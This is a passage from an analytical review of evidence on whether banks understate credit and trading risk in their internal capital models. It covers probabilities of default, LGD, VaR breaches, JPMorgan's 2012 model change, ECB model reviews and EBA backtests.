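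Eight banks are very few for such a comparison, however. The pricing model explained the most variation, 67% and 63%, at two banks with only 82 and 61 loans. The PD itself had no detectable relationship with the spread at either bank. The model adjusts for each quarter separately as well as for the loan features, and with that many variables it will fit 61 loans fairly closely by chance.

Plosser and Santos repeated the test after sorting the loans into ten similarly sized groups by the lead bank's capital. The explained share of the variation still rose with capital, but the increase was only marginally significant, and the result for the price per unit of risk became much weaker. So the prices give some support to the idea that low-capital banks left information out of their PDs. They are better data than the interest rates inferred for German loans, but they don't show whether the banks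 knew their PDs were too low.

In their later data, Jin and colleagues did not find that banks close to their regulatory capital minimum reported lower PDs on average. They also predicted each bank's PDs from measurable features of the loan and borrower, such as profitability and debt, and found that banks close to the minimum reported PDs closer to these predictions than other banks did. Jin and colleagues argue that a bank trying to understate risk would have reported PDs further from the predictions.

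This second finding is compatible with the price evidence. If a bank relied only on a company's accounts, its PDs would leave out what its loan officers had learned about the company, and so would explain its prices less well. The two studies conflict over whether banks with less capital report lower PDs. They cover different years and measure capital differently, so the newer result doesn't refute the older one, but it suggests that the link doesn't always hold in American bank lending. Jin and colleagues say that they cannot fully rule out biased PDs.

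### How much of the disagreement is noise

In both countries, most of the disagreement was about particular borrowers. Berg and Koziol traced only 5% of the variation in German PDs to lasting differences between banks, and Plosser and Santos's figures for individual loans are similar. In their data, the reporting bank and the quarter explain 5% of the variation in the deviations when these are measured in percentage points, and 14% when they are measured in per cent. Capital and the other bank characteristics in the main test together explain about 2%.

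For whole portfolios, by contrast, capital and changes over time explain about a third of the variation between banks, and adding lasting bank differences raises this to more than three quarters. The pattern is clearer in portfolios because errors about individual borrowers largely cancel out. Suppose a bank's PDs are 0.2 points lower than other banks' on average, and its estimate for any one borrower also varies by about 1 point in either direction. For a single loan, this noise hides the 0.2-point difference. Over 1,000 loans of equal size with independent errors, the noise averages out to about 0.03 points, and the difference is easy to see.

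Berg and Koziol examined which bank characteristics explained the lasting differences between banks' estimates. Even if capital accounted for all of these differences, it would explain only 5% of the variation in estimated default probabilities. A bias that explains so little of the disagreement about individual borrowers can still matter, because a bank's capital requirement depends on its whole portfolio. Their estimate of the effect on capital ratios allows for this because it applies to whole banks.

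Firestone and Rezende found even less sign of lasting differences in PDs. They used a Federal Reserve survey from May 2011 in which nine large US banks reported estimates for 659 shared loans. When they compared pairs of banks' PDs for the same loan, half of the pairs were within 17 basis points of each other, but more than a tenth were over 100 basis points apart. Only three banks' PDs differed significantly from the median bank's, by 33 to 62 basis points.

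The small sample is part of the reason. The typical bank rated 210 of the loans, and most of the lasting differences that Plosser and Santos found were smaller than 0.33 points. Firestone and Rezende suspected that a few very high PDs might be hiding other differences, but they still found only a few significant ones after excluding those PDs. They also found systematic differences for public companies with an outside rating but none for other borrowers. One would expect the opposite if banks exploited a lack of public information, although there were fewer loans to the other borrowers. They did not test whether the differences were related to the banks' capital.

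### Much larger differences in LGD

The nine banks disagreed far more consistently about LGD. Eight could be compared with the median bank, and all but one of them differed significantly from it. If the median bank gave a loan an LGD of 40.7%, the lowest bank would give it 27.9% and the highest 58.1%. Because required capital is proportional to LGD, the highest bank would need about twice as much capital as the lowest for the same portfolio.

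Firestone and Rezende give several legitimate reasons for this. Banks have little data on losses because few large borrowers default. They also differ in how they pursue bad debts and in whether they include very small loans, which tend to have high loss rates. The nine banks held smaller shares of loans to which they gave high LGDs, which suggests that they believed those estimates. But a bank might also hold more of a loan because a low LGD reduced the capital it required, or work hardest to lower the LGDs on its largest loans.

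Plosser and Santos found no link between LGDs and capital. This is a problem for the incentive explanation, because a lower LGD saves capital at any PD. They suggest that cutting a PD from 1.5% to 0.5% attracts less attention than the equivalent cut in LGD, from 36% to 12%. Those cuts reduce expected loss equally, but the LGD would need to fall only to about 24% to save as much capital as the PD cut. That smaller cut would still be conspicuous, but less so, which weakens their argument. They also suggest that banks have more choice over what information to put into a PD model, because they can draw on data from all companies, not only those that defaulted.

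### When regulators set the portfolio

Regulators have also asked banks to rate a common list of borrowers. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reports the largest such exercise in these years, which covered 32 international banks and a list of 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 large companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers to which it had an exposure, so the answers reflected ratings it actually used.

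The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. This pattern could arise if some banks scaled all their PDs down, but honest differences in calibration would also produce it. To show the effect on capital, the Committee assumed that each bank started with a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced its risk weights for these types of borrower with the median weights. The ratio stayed within one percentage point of 10% at 22 banks. It fell by more than a point at only two, by 2.2 points in the worse case, and rose by more than a point at the other eight. Most of the banks far from the median were therefore more cautious than their peers.

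The Committee did not relate the differences to the banks' capital. The exercise covered less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending and concentrated on borrowers that rarely default. Visits to 12 of the banks revealed some ordinary reasons for unusual estimates, such as applying data on medium-sized companies to very large ones.

These comparisons measure banks against each other, and none shows that the median estimate is right. In Germany, the best-capitalised banks reported PDs higher than their actual default rates, so part of the American gap may come from well-capitalised banks overestimating risk.

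The UK's Financial Services Authority, then the country's bank regulator, ran a similar exercise in 2011 and also found differences between banks in both PDs and LGDs. It later overrode some of the banks' estimates. The Bank of England's *Methodology note on calculating capital pressures* describes a minimum LGD that the regulator applied to corporate and institutional loans when it assessed how much capital UK banks needed. For lending to governments, the regulator told large banks to assume an LGD of at least 45%. *FSA forces UK banks to assume higher sovereign losses*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, described this as many times higher than the banks' own estimates.

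A minimum LGD limits how much capital a bank can save through a low estimate, whatever other banks report, so it avoids a weakness of comparing banks with one another. Plosser and Santos warn that if supervisors rely on formal comparisons, a bank may report the PD it expects other banks to report instead of the one it believes is right. The estimates would then move closer together without becoming more accurate.

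## Trading losses compared with banks' own forecasts

Trading results test a bank's risk estimates much faster than loan defaults do. Each day, a large bank forecasts how much it could lose on its trading positions, and a day later it can compare that forecast with the result. The forecast also helps determine how much capital the bank must hold, so a low forecast lowers the requirement, just as a low estimate of the probability of default does for loans.

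### How value-at-risk sets the capital requirement

Banks express their loss forecasts as value-at-risk (VaR). A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Since January 1998, banks have been able to base their capital requirement on their own VaR models instead of a standard method. The economist Philippe Jorion notes that banks widely adopted the models because they led to lower requirements in practice.

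For most of the period studied here, banks had to hold capital of at least three times their average ten-day VaR over the previous 60 days. Many banks estimate ten-day VaR by multiplying one-day VaR by the square root of 10, which is correct if each day's result is independent of the day before. A one-day VaR of $50 million therefore gives a ten-day VaR of $158 million and a capital requirement of $474 million. Regulators have since added other measures of trading risk, but they still check banks' models by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR.

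Such a day is called a breach. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99% model should produce 0.63 breaches a quarter on average. That average holds however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that doubles its positions should also double its VaR. Too many breaches therefore suggest that the forecast was too low, not merely that the bank took big risks.

Supervisors count the breaches over the past 250 trading days and raise the multiplier if there are more than four. The last column shows how far a bank would have to cut its reported VaR to cancel the increase.

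| Breaches in a year | Zone | Multiplier | Capital for a reported one-day VaR of $50 million | Cut in VaR that cancels the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | $474 million | – |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | $538 million | 12% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | $553 million | 14% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | $577 million | 18% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | $593 million | 20% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | $609 million | 22% |
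| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | $632 million | 25% |

In the green zone, the supervisor asks no special questions. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound and may have to provide much more detailed trading data. In the red zone, the supervisor presumes the model is inaccurate and can suspend it, which would force the bank to use a harsher standard method.

The higher multiplier is a weak penalty. If a bank understates its VaR by 20% and its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about eight breaches a year instead of two or three, and its multiplier will rise to about 3.75. That returns its capital requirement to what it would have been with an accurate VaR, but until the breaches accumulate, the bank holds a fifth less trading capital. A bank that understates its VaR by more than 25% has a lower capital requirement even at the maximum multiplier, unless the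 supervisor suspends its model. The multiplier therefore mostly corrects the understatement after a delay, and the main deterrent is what the supervisor might do.

### More breaches at banks with less equity

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses VaR figures and breaches from the published accounts of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, with 497 quarterly observations from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter over the whole period, close to the expected 0.63, but the average was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The low counts in calm years show that banks were overstating their trading risk then, perhaps to keep their breach counts well below the yellow zone.

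Begley and colleagues tested whether a bank's equity at the start of a quarter predicted its breaches during that quarter. They measured equity as a share of total assets, a ratio that a bank can't raise by reporting a low VaR. They compared each bank with its own average, adjusted for shocks common to all banks in a quarter, and controlled for size, profitability and market volatility.

A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's equity was followed by 1.17 more breaches of its value-at-risk (VaR) forecast in the next quarter. Using a simple bell-curve model, Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank with that much less equity understated its VaR by about 20%. In 2008 the VaR-based capital requirement averaged 4.1% of the banks' Tier 1 capital and reached 13.3% at Credit Suisse. Cutting that requirement by a fifth would therefore save a little under 1% of Tier 1 capital at the average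 bank and nearly 3% at Credit Suisse.

However, the 1.17 figure is for a very large fall in equity, from 6.3% of assets to about 3.9%. This is a fall of one standard deviation, which includes the differences between banks. Begley and colleagues also assume that each percentage point of equity matters more when a bank has little of it. That is reasonable given the theory, but when they used the plain equity ratio instead, the effect fell to about 0.4 breaches and was only marginally significant.

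The link between lower equity and more breaches was stronger when a bank had more to gain from reporting a low VaR. It was nearly twice as strong after a bank's share price fell by at least 5% in a quarter, a drop that makes raising new equity harder. From 2006 on, it appeared only at banks whose trading was large relative to their equity. It was more than twice as strong in the quarters when the whole financial sector was under the most stress. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more breaches, compared with about one at other times.

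### Whether the models simply failed in the crisis

This pattern could arise even if banks didn't understate risk to reduce their capital requirements. If some banks were badly prepared for the financial crisis, their models would have missed the rise in volatility, causing breaches, while losses elsewhere in the bank reduced their equity. Adjusting for each quarter doesn't remove this problem, because the crisis hit some banks much harder than others.

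When Begley and colleagues left out the period from mid-2007 to the end of 2009, the link between equity and breaches disappeared in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. This weakens their finding less than it might seem to, because breaches were so rare in the other years that there was little to explain. The theory also predicts more understatement when capital is expensive, as it was in the crisis. But unintentional model failures would be concentrated in the same years, so the timing can't show whether banks understated risk deliberately.

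More than half of the breaches were at UBS, Deutsche Bank and Credit Suisse, and UBS had 25 in a single quarter. Begley and colleagues found the negative link at 70% of the banks when they examined each one separately, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on these three banks, but its size might.

Credit Suisse's failure to predict some of its losses in early 2007 looks like an honest mistake. According to its accounts, the bank had two breaches in the first quarter, when markets moved more than its model had allowed for. It then introduced a new method for some of its equity risks, which would have raised its VaR at the end of 2006 from 89 to 105 million Swiss francs, and began using a longer period of historical data in its model. A bank trying to save capital would probably not have made these changes voluntarily.

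Banks had to update their models at least quarterly, so an honest failure to keep them current should not last. The link was nearly as strong when Begley and colleagues left out 2007 to allow for the time poorly prepared banks needed to adjust. It was weaker but still present when they controlled for each bank's breaches in the previous quarter. These checks make outdated models a less likely explanation, though they are less convincing if volatility kept rising through 2008 and some banks kept falling behind.

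Begley and colleagues mainly use the boundary between the green and yellow zones to separate the effect of incentives from that of model quality. They counted each bank's breaches over the past three quarters. A bank with three or fewer could expect to finish the year in the green zone, so it had reason to be careful. A bank with four or more could expect to land in the yellow zone anyway, which gave it less reason to avoid another breach. Model quality should change only gradually from three breaches to four, so a sudden jump at that point would suggest that banks were responding to incentives.

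There was a large jump in breaches at the boundary. Banks below it averaged 0.28 breaches in the next quarter, and banks above it averaged 2.38. In a narrower comparison, banks with two or three past breaches averaged 0.50, and those with four to seven averaged 2.48. The link between low equity and breaches was also stronger above the boundary.

However, the yellow group has only 24 observations, or 21 in the narrower comparison. Breaches cluster because markets stay turbulent for months, so a bank with five recent breaches will usually go on to have more than a bank with two. With so few observations, it is hard to tell a jump from a steep slope.

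Begley and colleagues repeated the test with the boundary deliberately misplaced at three, five and six past breaches, and found no statistically significant effect. In the full sample, however, the false boundaries gave about 0.9 extra breaches for each one-standard-deviation decrease in equity, compared with 1.5 at the true boundary. These estimates are too imprecise to show a clear difference. The contrast is sharper in the narrower sample, but that sample has only 67 observations, and the researchers were using them to adjust for every bank and every quarter as well.

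The incentive at the boundary is also less clear than the test requires. A bank with an accurate model and four breaches in three quarters has a 53% chance of getting through the next quarter without another and staying in the green zone. A fifth breach would raise its multiplier from 3.00 to 3.40, the largest single step in the schedule. That bank has more reason than any other to report cautiously, yet the test places it among the banks with less to lose. The boundary test therefore partly supports the capital explanation, but it doesn't rule out bad models.

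Banks with little equity may have kept their VaR low by using their discretion to choose mild assumptions about volatility. A bank's VaR should rise when the stock market has been volatile over the past year, and Begley and colleagues found that it rose less at these banks. The evidence is marginal for one year of past volatility and somewhat stronger for two. Weak banks may also have cut their trading positions after a turbulent year, which would legitimately hold down their VaR. But smaller positions also mean smaller losses, so this wouldn't explain the extra breaches.

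### Modelling choices that lower reported risk

If banks did keep VaR low on purpose, the rules allowed them several ways to do it. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) examines three choices that the rules leave open and finds that banks with less capital tend to choose less conservative methods. It also reports that banks using a less conservative simulation method had higher actual market risk but reported lower risk to the regulator.

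The most important choice is how to simulate losses. In historical simulation, a bank applies the market movements of, say, each of the past 250 days to its current positions and reads VaR off the few worst results. In Monte Carlo simulation, it uses past data to estimate how prices move together and then generates a large number of random scenarios, including combinations that never occurred. An earlier draft, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova's *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, gives estimates for 17 banks from 2002 to 2019:

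| Choice | Effect on reported VaR | Effect on breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo instead of other methods only | at least 10% higher | 57% fewer |
| Scaling up a one-day VaR instead of modelling ten days directly | at least 13% higher | 70% fewer |
| Using more than the required year of data | about 50% higher | 38% more |

None of these choices noticeably changed a bank's chance of getting a higher multiplier. Banks averaged only 0.35 breaches a quarter over this longer period, or about 1.4 a year, and it takes five in a year to leave the green zone. A bank could therefore adopt a less conservative model and have some additional breaches without its multiplier rising, at least until markets worsened.

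The estimates for Monte Carlo are the most convincing because banks using it had both higher VaR and fewer breaches. But banks seldom changed their method, so most of the evidence comes from comparing different banks. The 10% figure compares banks with themselves over time, but it is only marginally significant. Only Morgan Stanley changed the amount of data it used, so the 50% figure may reflect other differences between banks with long data histories and those without. The increase in breaches among banks with longer histories also came mainly from 2008 and 2009, when data from calmer years made VaR too low.

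In the draft, banks with little equity were about 30% less likely to make the conservative choice. But the draft is inconsistent about which holding-period method those banks prefer. It also associates scaling and longer histories with higher VaR, whereas *Risk Modelling* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2019), an abstract of the same project from five years earlier, associated both with lower or less accurate VaR at distressed banks. The finding about simulation methods is therefore more reliable than the findings about the other two choices.

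Historical simulation is also a normal choice for a bank. *Most EU banks use historical simulation approach to VAR*, a Risk.net article, reports that 72% of 54 European banks used it in a 2020 exercise by the European Banking Authority. The method is simpler and easier to explain to managers, and it doesn't require assumptions about the distribution of losses. A bank short of capital may also lack the money for an elaborate model. As with Colliard's respectable but optimistic credit models, the choice alone is weak evidence of motive.

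Model changes that needed a supervisor's approval provide a partial check. Mariathasan and colleagues found that low-equity banks were 12% to 14% less likely to move to a stricter model, but no more likely to move to a looser one. They infer that supervisors blocked looser models at low-equity banks, but their data cover only approved changes, so these banks may never have asked. The differences between low-equity and high-equity banks were also smaller in countries with more supervisors per bank.

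### Whether the penalties deter understatement

Sizova tested whether banks improve their models after breaches, using 252 model changes that the same 17 banks disclosed between 2002 and 2019. Of these, 146 lowered the bank's capital requirement. Changes to looser models saved banks more than $125 million of capital a quarter on average, while changes to stricter ones cost just over $50 million. The extra capital banks held because of breaches averaged at least $11 million a quarter, a penalty Sizova concludes is negligible for most banks.

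The comparison exaggerates the difference because the $11 million is an average over all quarters, including the roughly 90% in which a bank faced no surcharge. When a surcharge did apply, it must have averaged something like $110 million, which is close to the saving from a looser model. Even so, it is a weak punishment. Like the saving, the surcharge is a change in the capital a bank has to hold, not a fine it has to pay, and it ends once the breaches drop out of the 250-day window.

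Begley and colleagues also see a weakness in the surcharge's timing. A bank that understates its VaR when capital is scarce may not face the surcharge until months later, when shares are easier to sell, so it can in effect postpone raising capital. They suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital was when the bank reported. They also suggest comparing each bank's breaches with the average across banks, since a shock that no model could foresee should affect them all.

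Breaches did not seem to push banks to improve their models either. Sizova estimates that each additional breach in the past year made a bank 10 percentage points less likely to change its model and 4 points less likely to adopt a stricter one. When a bank already facing a surcharge did change its model, it tended to have more breaches afterwards. The changes may have been cosmetic, or banks may just revise their models during market turmoil, when breaches are common anyway.

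These results are not very stable. In the 2021 version of the paper, which covered 19 banks up to 2016, Sizova found that banks were slightly more likely to move to a stricter model after a breach. In the later version, they were less likely to. It seems safe to say that breaches did not strongly push banks towards stricter models, but not that breaches discouraged them from switching.

Sizova also looked at a 2013 US rule that required banks to measure and report trading risk in more detail. After the rule, US banks' reported VaR fell by about 35% relative to that of the non-US banks in the sample, while their breaches rose by a factor of about 1.5. US banks may really have taken less risk, because other US legislation from the same period restricted their trading, but the rise in breaches is harder to explain that way.

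In Sizova's figures, the banks' understatement of risk was concentrated between 2007 and 2010, when it was most dangerous. The banks had fewer breaches than a correct model would produce from 2002 to 2006 and again from 2011 to 2019. These figures don't support the general claim in the newest abstract on Sizova's website that banks "systematically underreport risk" and fail to improve their models despite pressure from regulators.

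Sizova's paper also criticises Basel III for halving the maximum surcharge, from 1 to 0.5. But the Committee's 2019 market-risk standard also halved the basic multiplier, from 3 to 1.5, so the surcharge can still raise the multiplier by up to a third. A more useful finding is that banks that changed their models while under a surcharge had fewer breaches in countries where supervisors received more training. This fits the arithmetic of the multiplier, which leaves most of the deterrence to people who can tell whether breaches came from a bad model or bad luck.

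### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

Two investigations into JPMorgan Chase offer some evidence of what people inside the bank were thinking, which statistics on breaches can't show. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had built a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who traded the portfolio, the "London Whale". The trades cost the bank about $6.2 billion, as Begley and colleagues note.

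In January 2012 the portfolio pushed both the office and the whole bank above their internal VaR limits. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the bank raised the limits temporarily and, at the end of the month, switched the office to a new VaR model. The new model cut the portfolio's VaR by about half, which brought the office back under its limit and left room for larger trades. In May, as losses mounted, the bank went back to the old model, and its published average VaR for the office in the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million.

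JPMorgan's own review, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), attributes part of the fall to a mistake. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the measured volatility.

The review also shows that people in the office wanted a lower VaR. The trader who asked for the new model thought the old one overstated the risk, and the employee who built it reported to that trader. Work on the new model began in 2011, before the office exceeded its limit. After exceeding the limit, the office pressed for quick approval, and that pressure may have led the bank's model reviewers to overlook problems.

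Neither document shows that anyone made the spreadsheet error deliberately, or that the new model's main purpose was to save regulatory capital. Senior managers had told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, but the immediate benefit of the new model was relief from an internal limit, which JPMorgan had set to protect itself. JPMorgan's shareholders bore the whole loss. The traders may well have believed that the lower figure was right. Still, an error that doubled VaR would have taken the office even further over its limit, and someone would almost certainly have looked for the cause.

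## What supervisors' reviews and later default data show

Researchers have mostly judged banks' estimates from outside, but supervisors can inspect the models and check how banks produced those estimates. The European Central Bank (ECB), which took over supervision of the euro area's biggest banks in November 2014, carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2017 and 2019. These covered the most important credit models and almost all the models for trading risk. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) reports more than 5,800 deficiencies, about 30% of them serious.

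### What the inspectors found

Inspectors found few credit models without a serious problem. For loans to households and small firms, they found at least one serious problem with the probability of default (PD) estimates in 67% of investigations, and with the loss given default (LGD) estimates in 95% of the investigations that examined them. For loans to large companies and banks, they found a serious problem with these estimates in 96% of investigations.

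Repairing a model takes a year or more, so the ECB often imposed a "limitation" in the meantime. *Taming internal models* (2021), an ECB newsletter article, reports that most limitations multiplied the bank's estimates by a set factor or set a minimum for them. The limitations and the model changes that the ECB approved during the review together raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12%, or €275 billion. The average bank's ratio of common equity, the highest-quality capital, to risk-weighted assets fell by about 0.7 percentage points. The median increase per investigation was 10% and the mean was 26%, so some models were far worse than the rest.

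The ECB's (2021) statement to the press that the banks "held more risks than they previously estimated" is a little stronger than the evidence. The ECB also imposed limitations where it couldn't tell how much capital a bank needed, especially for LGDs on large companies, for which it often used the regulator's standard values as a floor. A limitation can only raise a requirement, so the €275 billion total doesn't show how often banks overstated risk. On the other hand, the total leaves out the corrections some banks made by improving their models or giving them up before the inspectors arrived.

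Some of the errors were simple. In one of the ECB's worked examples, a bank grows from 500 borrowers to 2,400 over seven years while its yearly default rate falls from 5.0% to 2.3%. The rules require the bank to average the seven yearly rates, which gives 3.1%. Inspectors found several banks instead dividing total defaults by total borrowers. In the example this gives a lower figure, 2.7%, because the recent years, when default rates were low, have the most borrowers. Other banks counted customers who had no loan or credit line and so were unlikely to default.

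A bank's choice of years can matter more. In another example, the average default rate is 1.6% over 2005 to 2017 but only 0.8% over 2013 to 2017. The shorter period meets the five-year minimum but leaves out the financial crisis. With the standard foundation inputs, using 0.8% instead of 1.6% lowers the capital for a loan of 100 from 8.61 to 6.79. This can happen without the bank misjudging any borrower, and the file would look much the same whether the modeller was careless or knew the shorter period would lower the capital.

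### What determined the size of the add-ons

Beyer and Kund's *Severity over quantity. Drivers of supervisory capital add-ons in internal ratings-based models* examines 267 inspections between 2014 and 2020 that ended in a limitation. The total number of deficiencies didn't predict how much the limitation raised a bank's risk-weighted assets, but the number in the most severe of the ECB's four categories did. Each deficiency in that category was associated with an increase in risk-weighted assets of about 0.05% of the bank's total assets, or €250 million for a bank with €500 billion in assets.

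This result follows partly from how the categories are defined, because the ECB grades a deficiency by its actual or potential effect on things such as the bank's capital requirement. Severe deficiencies were also more common where banks had broken the rules on handling data, which is more informative. Bad data suggests neglect more than manipulation, although a bank has less reason to fix errors that happen to keep its capital requirement low.

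Banks with more capital above their minimum received larger add-ons, the opposite of what one would expect if weak banks understated risk most. Beyer and Kund point out that understating risk may itself have raised these banks' capital ratios. They say their findings are robust to this problem, but the tests they report in detail use profitability and loan losses, not the capital surplus. Supervisors may also have been more willing to impose a large add-on on a bank that had enough capital to meet it.

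The add-ons amounted to tens of billions of euros of extra capital. The fines the ECB had imposed on banks for any reason by the end of 2020 totaled €44.3 million. A bank whose model failed inspection mainly had to hold the capital it should have held already. So the ECB made understatement easier to detect but did much less to raise the penalty for it.

### A more distant supervisor

The transfer of supervision to the ECB also let researchers test whether national supervisors had been lenient. In Germany, the largest banks moved to the ECB while smaller ones stayed with the national authorities, but both groups were subject to the same capital rules. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) used the German credit register to follow companies that borrowed from both groups.

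Before the change, the larger banks reported risk weights 8.2 percentage points lower for the same company, although their loss rates were 0.6 points higher. Afterwards, their risk weights rose by about 7 points relative to the smaller banks', which closed most of the gap. Loss rates didn't change, so the loans had probably not become riskier. Among banks of similar size, risk weights and estimated default probabilities also rose more at those whose supervisory teams had fewer members from the home country.

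PDs rose by only 4.1% relative to the smaller banks'. Raising a PD of 1% by that much adds about 1.3 points to the risk weight, so most of the 7 points must have come from something else, such as LGDs or supervisory add-ons. This may also explain why Behn and colleagues, who looked at PDs, found larger banks slightly more cautious than smaller ones from 2008 to 2012.

Haselmann and colleagues found that banks with heavy losses did not report lower risk than healthier banks for the same company. Such banks should have done so if national supervisors had been trying to protect troubled banks. Supervisors seem instead to have been more lenient with larger banks, which fits the idea that large banks have more influence over a nearby supervisor. It fits less well with Böhnke and colleagues' suggestion that authorities relax the rules when a bank's survival is at stake.

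The new arrangement made the larger banks' models worse at predicting which of their safer borrowers would default, while models at banks under national supervision improved. The spread of the larger banks' PDs also narrowed by 6% relative to the smaller banks'. A model that gives every company a PD of 1% may be right on average and still be useless for choosing borrowers. Haselmann and colleagues conclude that the ECB treated banks more equally but knew less about them. When a company borrowed from both groups, the larger banks cut their lending to it by about 10% more than the smaller banks did, and risky borrowers shifted towards the smaller banks.

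Banks could also change their models in response to a test. The economists Friederike Niepmann and Viktors Stebunovs studied the European stress tests of 2014 and 2016, in which banks projected their losses in a recession specified by supervisors. They separated the effect of the new scenario from that of changes in the banks' models. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the new scenario made the model changes that lowered projected losses most, and the changes were larger at banks that relied more on the IRB approach. Supervisors reviewed the projections, so they may have been responsible for some of the changes. Still, it is hard to see why honest improvements would be largest at the banks that the new scenario affected most.

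### Reported PDs against defaults since 2017

The most direct recent evidence comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), which collects each bank's PDs and defaults by rating grade. *Systematic Backtesting of Probability of Default Models with Regulatory Data* (Casellina, Chionsini and colleagues, 2026), an EBA staff paper, used these data for loans to small and medium-sized companies at 45 banks. The sample had 2,250 observations, each covering one grade at one bank in one year.

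| Year | Reported PD | Defaults | Loans failing the standard test | Loans failing the corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 26.0% | 6.7% |
| 2019 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| 2020 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| 2021 | 2.0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| 2022 | 1.9% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 2.3% |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 17.2% | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 2.1% | 1.4% | 12.1% | 0.0% |

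Reported probabilities of default (PDs) were above default rates in every year, by a factor of 1.5 on average. But in Germany, PDs under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach were too low in every year from 2008 to 2012.

An average can hide a bank whose PDs are too low behind others whose PDs are too high, and one bank's spare capital can't cover another's losses. Casellina and colleagues therefore tested each grade separately with a binomial test. If a grade has n borrowers and their defaults are independent, the PD fails when the default rate in a year reaches roughly

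PD + 1.645 × √(PD × (1 − PD) / n)

With a factor of 1.645, a correct PD should fail the test only 5% of the time. For 200 borrowers with a PD of 5%, the expected number of defaults is 10 and the limit is about 15. Over the whole period, 16.7% of the loans were in grades whose PDs were too low by this test.

When a grade has thousands of borrowers, the limit lies very close to the PD, so a small difference between the default rate and the PD counts as a failure. One grade with loans of about €29 billion had 9,493 borrowers and a PD of 1.54%, which implies 146 defaults. It had 166 and failed, but it would have passed if its PD had been only 0.036 percentage points higher. Without that failure, the share for 2023 would have been 13.5% instead of 17.2%.

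### Why correlated defaults change the answer

Companies don't default independently. Bad luck at individual companies averages out over a large group, but a recession hits all of them at once, so its effect doesn't average out. A correct probability of default (PD) will therefore fail the standard test in many bad years.

The corrected test allows for correlation between defaults, using the same kind of model as the capital formula. For the 200 borrowers with a probability of default (PD) of 5%, a correlation of 5% raises the limit from 15 defaults to 20. Because downturns tend to last, the test can also allow for a strong link from one year to the next, which raises the limit to 27. In simulations with 10,000 borrowers, a correct PD of 5% and a correlation of 5%, the standard test wrongly rejected the PD about 37% of the time.

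With correlations of 5% to 10% and 80% of the economy's condition carrying over to the next year, only 2.9% to 3.5% of the loans failed the test. That is no more than chance would produce, since correct PDs should fail about 5% of the time. The last column of the table uses the 5% correlation. Even the standard test rejected only 13.4% of the grades, fewer than one might expect from large groups with perfectly accurate PDs.

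The correction is generous, though, because making the economy's condition more persistent in this model also makes its swings larger. With 80% persistence, a correlation of 5% works like one of nearly 13% in any one year, and 10% works like nearly 24%. Casellina and colleagues say they chose the specification to show how far the result can move, not because it is more realistic. Persistence in their own data appears to be about 40%, although eight years are too few to measure it well. At that level, 3.5% to 5.5% of the loans fail, which is still close to what chance would produce.

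But the failures were spread unevenly across banks. About a fifth of the banks had none in eight years. At one bank, more than half of the loans failed the standard test every year from 2018 to 2024. A long local downturn could explain this, but so could the bank setting its model's risk estimates too low and not correcting them.

Casellina and colleagues also tested for lasting errors using the second-highest default rate in the whole period, so that one exceptional year can't decide the result. With a PD of 1% and a correlation of 5%, a grade fails if its second-highest default rate over eight years exceeds 2.27%. Grades holding 16.1% of the loans failed. The test doesn't account for persistence, and their simulations show that correct PDs would fail it about 11% of the time if persistence were 40%. The result is therefore only slightly worse than chance, but it is less reassuring than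 the 3% figure.

Raising the failing PDs just enough to pass would lower the banks' combined Tier 1 capital ratio by 0.10 percentage points under the standard test and by 0.04 under the corrected one. The worst-affected bank's ratio would fall by 1.4 points under the standard test. The combined figures are small partly because these loans make up only about 5.5% of the banks' risk-weighted assets. Under the standard test, risk-weighted assets for the loans themselves would rise by 3% to 11%, depending on the year. This increase is far below the 76% capital shortfall that Behn and colleagues calculated for German loans, but they replaced every PD with the actual default rate instead of correcting only the failing ones.

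### Whether this overturns the earlier findings

The EBA data make it hard to argue that banks using their own models always report default probabilities that are too low. The data are much weaker evidence about what banks did before 2013, or why they did it.

One reason is that the samples contain different loans. The German shortfall came mostly from companies with PDs of 0.1% or less, while the average PD in the EBA data is about 2%. Small firms default often enough for a bank to see its mistakes, so the theory predicts less understatement for them. Even within the EBA data, most of the test failures were among safer borrowers. Of the loans with a PD below 1%, 6.8% failed the corrected test with a 5% correlation, compared with 0.4% of the others.

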